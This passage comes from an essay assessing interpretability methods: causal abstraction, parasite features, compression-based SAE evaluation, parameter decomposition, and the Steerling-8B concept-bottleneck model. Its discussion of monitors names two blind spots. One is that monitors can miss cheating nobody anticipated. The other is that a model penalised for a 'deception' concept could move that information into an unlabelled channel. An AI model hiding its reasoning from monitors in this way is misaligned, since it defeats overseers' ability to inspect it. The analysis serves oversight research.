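One obvious reply to the 2025 theorem is to allow only linear maps, but this would miss some variables that networks use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the restriction some support, because later parts of a network can easily use linearly stored information, and when the paper was written nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But the paper also mentions small recurrent networks with variables that the restriction would miss. These networks store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position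 in the vector's length.

Linear maps can also mislead, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Language models represent whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, and they also have directions that make the next verb singular or plural. No competent model uses the subject's gender to decide the verb's number, but a linear map can join the two, so that swapping in the state for "woman" pushes the model from "is" towards "are". When the team tested Pythia 1B using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the swaps strongly produced the effects that this nonsensical algorithm predicts. They call such a variable a parasite feature.

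The second example is harder to reject than an algorithm that nobody believes, because it concerns a plausible hypothesis about how models add two-digit numbers. To compute 27 + 64 = 91, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map found it and worked well on new sums.

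When the team then deleted the two dimensions the map had picked out, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. About 45% of sums need a carry if the final digits are random, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have done far worse. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have had another record of it. But the same map could also use the presence of a carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which suggests that it had joined two unrelated directions here too.

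A more promising reply to the theorem is to require explanations to generalise, meaning that they should predict what the network does in new situations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that every network implements every suitable algorithm in a minimal sense, but argues that this rarely explains anything. It cites Huang and colleagues, who in 2025 used internal variables found with linear maps to predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as prices given in Turkish lira.

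This requirement would rule out the map that failed on new names. It might not rule out the carry variable, because the map for that variable worked on new sums, and any correct method of addition predicts the same answers to ordinary sums. Deleting the supposed variable therefore seems a necessary extra check. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in a network a variable is.

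All these limits favour simple maps. In the 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards linear maps but that they cannot justify this formally. Without a justification, preferring simple maps might bring back the human judgement that causal tests were supposed to replace. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that a simple algorithm is more likely to be the one a network really uses, because networks that generalise well tend to find compact solutions.

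This is a good reason to prefer simplicity, but something simple for a network may still be hard for a person to understand. A linear map can mix thousands of neurons, and nobody could follow it by reading the numbers. Limiting the map restricts how complicated the translation can be, but the translated concept may still be unfamiliar. Human preferences matter more at the start, when a researcher chooses which algorithm to test.

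### Counting bits

A compression test doesn't require anyone to propose an algorithm first. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a code for sending a network's activations to a receiver. For each token, the sender names the active features and gives their strengths. The receiver also needs a copy of the dictionary, which the sender transmits only once. Description length is the total number of bits sent. Under the minimum description length principle, the best dictionary is the one that makes this total smallest for a given accuracy.

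With $L_0$ active features, a dictionary of $D$ features and $B$ bits for each strength, the message for one token needs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Suppose 16 features are active out of 16,384. Each name takes 14 bits, which makes 224 bits. The order of the names doesn't matter, and this saves $\log_2(16!) \approx 44$ bits, so naming the features takes about 180 bits. At 7 bits each, the strengths add another 112.

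A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features, but each name becomes longer. The formula gives these figures for GPT-2:

| Way of sending the activations for one token | Numbers sent | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | 768 | 5,376 |
| An SAE with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 |
| A dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied by 7 where their formula adds 7. The SAE has the shortest code either way, but the comparison favours it because it loses 7% of the variance, while the other two methods lose none.

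This standard also corrects a fault of ordinary SAE training, which rewards a dictionary for activating few features, even if it does so by adding one for "blue square". Suppose "blue" and "square" each apply to 10% of inputs, independently. Recording whether each applies takes about 0.94 bits per input. A dictionary with separate features for "blue square", "blue but not square" and "square but not blue" has fewer active features on average (0.19 instead of 0.20) but takes 0.95 bits, so description length favours the two-feature dictionary. If blue things were usually square, so that 8% of inputs were both, the three-feature dictionary would take only 0.69 bits, and description length would favour including "blue square".

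Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs that reconstructed the images equally well. Small dictionaries learned dots and fragments, and very large ones learned whole digits that looked like copies of the training images. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but we judge this by how they look. A similar measure did not reliably match Bricken and colleagues' impressions of a language model's features. The measure may have been bad, or a language model's most economical features may be less readable than pen strokes.

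A short code can be unreadable, as a compressed text file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each feature separately and add up the explanations. This excludes codes in which the meaning of one feature depends on all the others. The requirement is reasonable, but they impose it for the benefit of human readers, and it doesn't guarantee that any single feature will be familiar.

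Description length also differs from surprise accounting in what has to be explained. A few bits are enough to describe the outputs of ARC's small circuit, which are always TRUE, but surprise accounting gives a total of 23 bits because the explanation has to show how that answer follows from the arrangement of the gates. Similarly, a dictionary of features describes a network's activations without showing how its weights produce them.

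### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition applies the idea of a short description to the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains each part as a small mechanism that reads one direction in the incoming activations, $v_c$, and writes to another direction, $u_c$. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that they be as simple as possible, and that the network need only a few of them for any one input. In 2025 researchers used these methods mostly on toy networks, where they knew the right answer and could check that the method found it.

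Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its 24 main matrices into about 10,000 working parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token.

The team tested which parts the model needs by removing the others. Removing them all at once is too weak a test, because a decomposition could pass it by having a special part for every training text. Those parts would reproduce the model's answers like a lookup table without explaining how it works. The team therefore required that removing any combination of the supposedly unneeded parts preserve the model's output, and trained an adversary to look for the combinations that changed it most.

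The results are encouraging in several ways:

- When the team allowed eight times as many parts, the number that the model used stayed at about 6,500–7,000. Comparable methods based on activations used nearly every feature they were given, so larger dictionaries produced more features.
- Many parts respond to something recognisable, such as the word "it" or forms of the verb "to be". In an odd-one-out test with a language model as judge, the parts did about as well as features from those other methods.
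- One pair of parts makes several attention heads look at recent tokens. Researchers who examined the heads one at a time would have missed that a single mechanism was responsible.
- The team changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one part by hand.

But the decomposition is far from complete. With only the needed parts switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. After the adversary had searched for harmful combinations of "unneeded" parts for 20 steps, the divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so some of these combinations matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can exploit random noise in circuits that the model isn't really using, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

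They are also not sure that they are minimising the right thing. Their method looks for a short description of the weights that a network uses on each input, but they want a short description of the computation, and nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is. Researchers who use compression must therefore choose what to describe and in what code, and a different choice could favour different concepts.

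### Judging methods by what they achieve

Some researchers would rather avoid these disputes and judge a method by its usefulness. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for this in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. In the team's view, researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but they should limit their time on this and finish with a proxy task to check that they have found something.

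Nanda and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest method that might work. To find out whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, for example, a researcher could question the model, read its chain of thought or train a probe. The researcher would have a reason to train an SAE or invent a new method only if these failed. This is useful because researchers can find interesting features with a method and still learn nothing that they could not have learned by asking the model.

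Methods that use a model's internals have a mixed record against such baselines. In Li and colleagues' tests, reading the text worked at least as well as querying the activations, whereas Bazzani and Mossing's natural language autoencoders did better than reading the text on some tasks. Activation oracles were better at finding secret words than an earlier technique, but that technique also used the model's internals, so a pragmatist would still want to know how often an investigator could get the word just by talking to the model.

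Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He still wants to fully understand how networks work, partly because someone who understands a mechanism can more easily work out why a model is behaving strangely. He thinks the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful accounts of networks. A commenter objects that full human understanding is unattainable because no person could hold all the detail a model has learned about the world. That seems right if understanding means knowing everything at once, but it is less of a problem if a person only needs to be able to investigate any given part.

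Critics of the pragmatic approach also doubt that researchers can tell in advance which work will be useful. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* imagines Newton or Darwin trying to predict the benefits of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that judging methods against baselines selects for whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. These objections have some force, but a field without measurable tasks can also spend years producing explanations that only look good, as happened with saliency maps.

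Usefulness has an advantage over the human-interpretable standard for alien concepts, because a method can pass without anyone recognising the concepts it relies on. If a monitor predicts from a model's activations which of the model's programs will crash, we can check its predictions by running the programs, whether it uses a familiar idea of a bug or a pattern that no programmer has noticed.

The disadvantage is that researchers have to know what to measure. They can build a proxy task for deception because they have a concept of deception and can produce examples of it. Hiding a secret in a model and seeing whether an investigator finds it is a better test of discovery, but a person still has to think of the secret. A monitor could get a perfect score on a cheating benchmark and still miss the model cheating in a way that no one had thought to include.

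## Training models to use human concepts

The standards described so far apply to a trained network, whatever concepts it has learned. Developers could instead try to prevent a model from learning alien concepts by giving it a list of human concepts and training it to use them.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each number stands for a concept that researchers named before training. The network turns its input into these numbers and then computes its answer from them. A bird classifier, for example, might score a photograph for "hooked beak", "webbed feet" and "red breast", then choose a species from a weighted sum of the scores. Anyone can see how much each concept contributed, correct a wrong score and see how the answer changes. However, every training example needs labels for the concepts as well as for the answer.

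A few hundred concepts might be enough for birds, but no list covers everything that helps to predict text. If the list leaves out British spelling, a strict bottleneck has to predict British texts badly or store the information under another name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) calls the second outcome leakage, giving the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Bottlenecks for models that generate text or images therefore include an unnamed channel, a set of unlabelled variables that hold whatever the named concepts leave out. This reduces the need for named concepts to carry unrelated information, but it also lets the model use concepts that people may not recognise.

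### The concept library

Madsen and colleagues work at the company Guide Labs, which released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. The team built its list of concepts in three steps:

1. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags.
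2. An algorithm grouped similar tags. The language model helped to discard incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates.
3. The team trained a smaller model to recognise the resulting concepts and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The final list has 33,732 entries. Most are topics, such as Mediterranean cuisine or gradient descent, and 38% belong to science. About 80 describe tone, and only 8 concern AI alignment, so the list has few terms for a model's motives. The labels are also noisy. A judge model gave the smaller model's labels an average score of 2.94 on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage).

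A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group, so the team also showed nine annotators lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27% and found none in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other annotators had written and 2.08 to 2.72 for the names of related concepts.

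The library's names therefore seem about as good as human ones, although the language model had seen the original tags and the people had seen only the word lists. Because the study tested the library before any model had learned from it, it cannot show whether the variable Steerling calls "Mediterranean cuisine" represents Mediterranean cuisine.

### The concept module

In an ordinary language model, the last layer's activations $h$ go straight to a final step that gives each possible token a score, called a logit. Steerling first splits them into three parts:

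$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j.$$

Here $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is the activity of named concept $i$, and $K_i$ is its direction. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ do the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual, meaning everything left over. The final step is linear, so the logit of token $y$, with output weights $W_y$, splits in the same way:

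$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

The first two terms divide further into one contribution per concept. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, so a person could read the whole list.

This decomposition is exact, but only because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. An SAE trained on the last layer of any language model would give an equally exact one if researchers counted its reconstruction error as a third part. The real difference is that Steerling learned to predict text with the concepts in place. Four kinds of training pressure give them work to do:

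- A named concept should be active somewhere in each passage that has its label. If its activity on three tokens is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model's estimate that the concept is present is $1 - 0.5\times0.8\times0.9 = 0.64$, and training pushes this towards 1.
- The unnamed concepts should reconstruct what the named ones leave out.
- A penalty discourages the named and unnamed parts from varying together.
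- Training randomly removes the residual some of the time, so the model cannot rely on it too heavily.

To limit leakage, the team also replaced the model's own concept activities with the correct labels for part of training. In a test with a smaller model, they kept making the replacement half the time in one run and phased it out in another. A judge model then rated how well the tokens each concept promotes match its name. The score rose to about 3.7 out of 5 in the first run but levelled off near 2.6 in the second. Both models predicted text equally well, so learning to predict text was evidently not enough to keep the names accurate.

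The module also covers only the last step of the calculation. The 32 layers before it are an ordinary transformer, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. Steerling could select the topic "state elections" through calculations that nobody can follow, and the list of concepts would show only the topic.

### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues report that the module imposes a small penalty that does not grow with scale. They trained models with and without the module, using both a left-to-right design and Steerling's, which fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64. The module takes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling, because the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the network grows.

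The target compute budgets in this comparison run from $6\times10^{18}$ to about $3\times10^{20}$ operations, a factor of roughly 50, although the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these budgets, and there is no model of the same size without the module to compare it with. Any estimate of the module's effect on performance at 8 billion weights is therefore an extrapolation.

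Loss, the error in predicting text, fell faster with compute in the models that had the module, so the fitted curves do not quite show a constant penalty either. Taken literally, they imply that the module would eventually make models better. Madsen and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the smallest models, in which the concept library leaves little room for anything else. The runs give no sign that the penalty grows, but they are not enough to determine its size at large scale.

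Steerling's average score on seven standard tests is 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times more compute, average 57.8%, so Steerling is about 10% behind in relative terms. Its results range from 3 points ahead of LLaMA 2 to 16 points behind OLMo 2. The closest comparison is probably LLaDA, which also fills in hidden tokens. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the longer report, LLaDA scored 61.8% with only about twice as much compute as Steerling.

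The gap is wider after instruction fine-tuning. On a different set of six tests, Steerling averages 33.6% and five comparable models average 45.4%. Differences in training data could explain much of this gap, since Steerling saw little mathematics or code until late in training. All these models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so nobody knows how much the approach would reduce a leading model's performance.

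### Whether understanding improves with scale

The most striking claim in the paper is that a model of this kind becomes easier to understand as it grows. Madsen and colleagues base it on four measures, all of which improved with compute in the smaller models. For Steerling itself they report:

| Measure | Trend with compute | After pretraining | After mid-training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
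| Error in detecting named concepts | fell | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed parts | fell | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of prediction from all concepts | rose | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between names and promoted tokens (1–5) | rose | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The detection error looks tiny because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. In one sample, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a guesser that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) gives better evidence that detection works. The model scores a passage that contains a concept higher than one that doesn't about 96% of the time. But Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) measured detection this way in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*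 and found that it stayed flat across three model sizes. Of their four measures, they describe only the independence of the model's pathways as improving with scale.

The overlap between named and unnamed parts nearly doubled during fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may behave differently in conversations than in ordinary documents. The overlap measure detects only linear relationships, so the two parts could also share information in nonlinear ways that it misses.

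The share of the prediction that comes from concepts is easy to misread because it combines named and unnamed concepts. The remaining 11–15% comes from the residual. If named concepts contribute 4.5 to a logit, unnamed ones 2 and the residual 0.5, the published measure gives 93%. It would also give 93% if named concepts contributed 0.5 and unnamed ones 6, even though very little of the prediction would then come from named concepts. The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If concepts contributed 10 and −9 and the residual contributed 1, it would give 95%, even though the residual would supply half of the final logit of 2.

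The improved match between concept names and promoted tokens is the best support for the claim, because training does not directly reward that match. However, the same language model named the concepts and judged the match. The match score also peaked near 4 in the first third of Steerling's pretraining and then fell to 3.73, so more training did not always help.

Three of the four measures therefore measure things the training was designed to improve, and a language model judged the fourth. None involves a person predicting what Steerling will do. It is encouraging that larger models meet these training targets better, but this is much weaker evidence than showing that people understand larger models better. Guide Labs describes itself as a product-focused research company and offers a platform built on Steerling, so it has a commercial interest in the stronger claim. It has also released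 the model's weights, so others can check that claim.

Intervening on the concepts tests more directly whether they do what their names suggest. After pretraining, the team could not activate about a third of the concepts by adding their directions to the model's activations, however strongly it added them. The team then trained the model to respond to such changes. On a scale from 0 to 2, the finished base model scored 1.25 for expressing the chosen concept and 1.06 for the quality of its writing. An earlier version scored 0.91 and 1.59 when the concept was described in the prompt instead, which is about as good overall.

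*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tried setting Steerling's concepts by hand in a medical task. It concludes that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors, even though the models represented the relevant information almost perfectly. The study describes Steerling's concept library as medical, but only about 8% of the concepts are medical, so the library may have lacked some that the task required.

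### What could collect in the unnamed channel

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) looked at which tokens the unnamed concepts promote. These tokens include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, typing errors and broken characters. A list of topics happened to omit these things, but people know them well, so an unnamed concept need not be unfamiliar to people. The unnamed concepts typically scored 0.20–0.30 on a measure of coherence, compared with 0.35–0.45 for the named ones, though the two groups' scores overlap a lot.

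A more capable model could use the unnamed channel for less familiar concepts. The library of named concepts comes from tags that a language model wrote about existing text, so it contains only ideas that already have words. If a future model found a better concept than any in the library, training would push it into the unnamed channel, because the penalty on overlap keeps the named concepts separate. The published share of the prediction that comes from concepts would stay high, since it includes both named and unnamed ones. Developers could detect the shift by reporting the named share separately and checking whether it falls as models improve. They would then at least know to look for the new concepts in the unnamed channel, whereas an ordinary network gives them no such place to start.

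Steerling's training also stopped at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The leading models then go through reinforcement learning, and the meanings of some of o3's words seem to have drifted during that stage. The meanings of named concepts might drift too, especially since in the smaller model the names stayed accurate only while the team kept supplying correct labels.

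Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model for the concepts it uses as well as for its answers. This looks risky, because a model that lost reward for using a concept named "deception" could learn to carry the same information in the unnamed channel. Steerling's concepts do feed into its output, so a forum discussion, *Steerling-8B*, goes too far in suggesting that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable when the concepts have no effect on its decisions.

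### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers have tried to make a model's calculations easier to follow without choosing any concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained language models while forcing most of the weights to stay at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed everything that a model did not need for a simple task, leaving only the circuit, the part of the network that does the task.

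On average, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in unrestricted (dense) models with similar loss. Deleting only a circuit's few neurons severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Larger circuits could match the full model as closely as the team wanted, so a circuit's size depends partly on how much accuracy researchers require.

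Forcing more weights to zero makes a model less capable. Larger sparse models offered a better compromise between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number by current standards. As a partial workaround, they trained sparse models together with existing dense ones, using linear maps called bridges to convert activations between the two. A circuit in the sparse model might then help explain the dense one.

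*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights. It compared two sparse models, one trained on computer code and one on simple stories, with dense models that included a small Pythia. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had their own explanation, far more than in the dense ones. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which inflates the overall share because most of the weights are zero by design, so the meaningful figure is the one for nonzero weights.

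Like the training that made DINOv3's features compact, weight sparsity favours a simple form, and so a shorter description length, but it doesn't guarantee familiar concepts. A small circuit could still depend on a neuron that nobody can name. Researchers could trace that neuron's inputs and effects, so they would have a much better chance of learning its concept than that of an unnamed direction in Steerling, where every activation depends on 32 dense layers.
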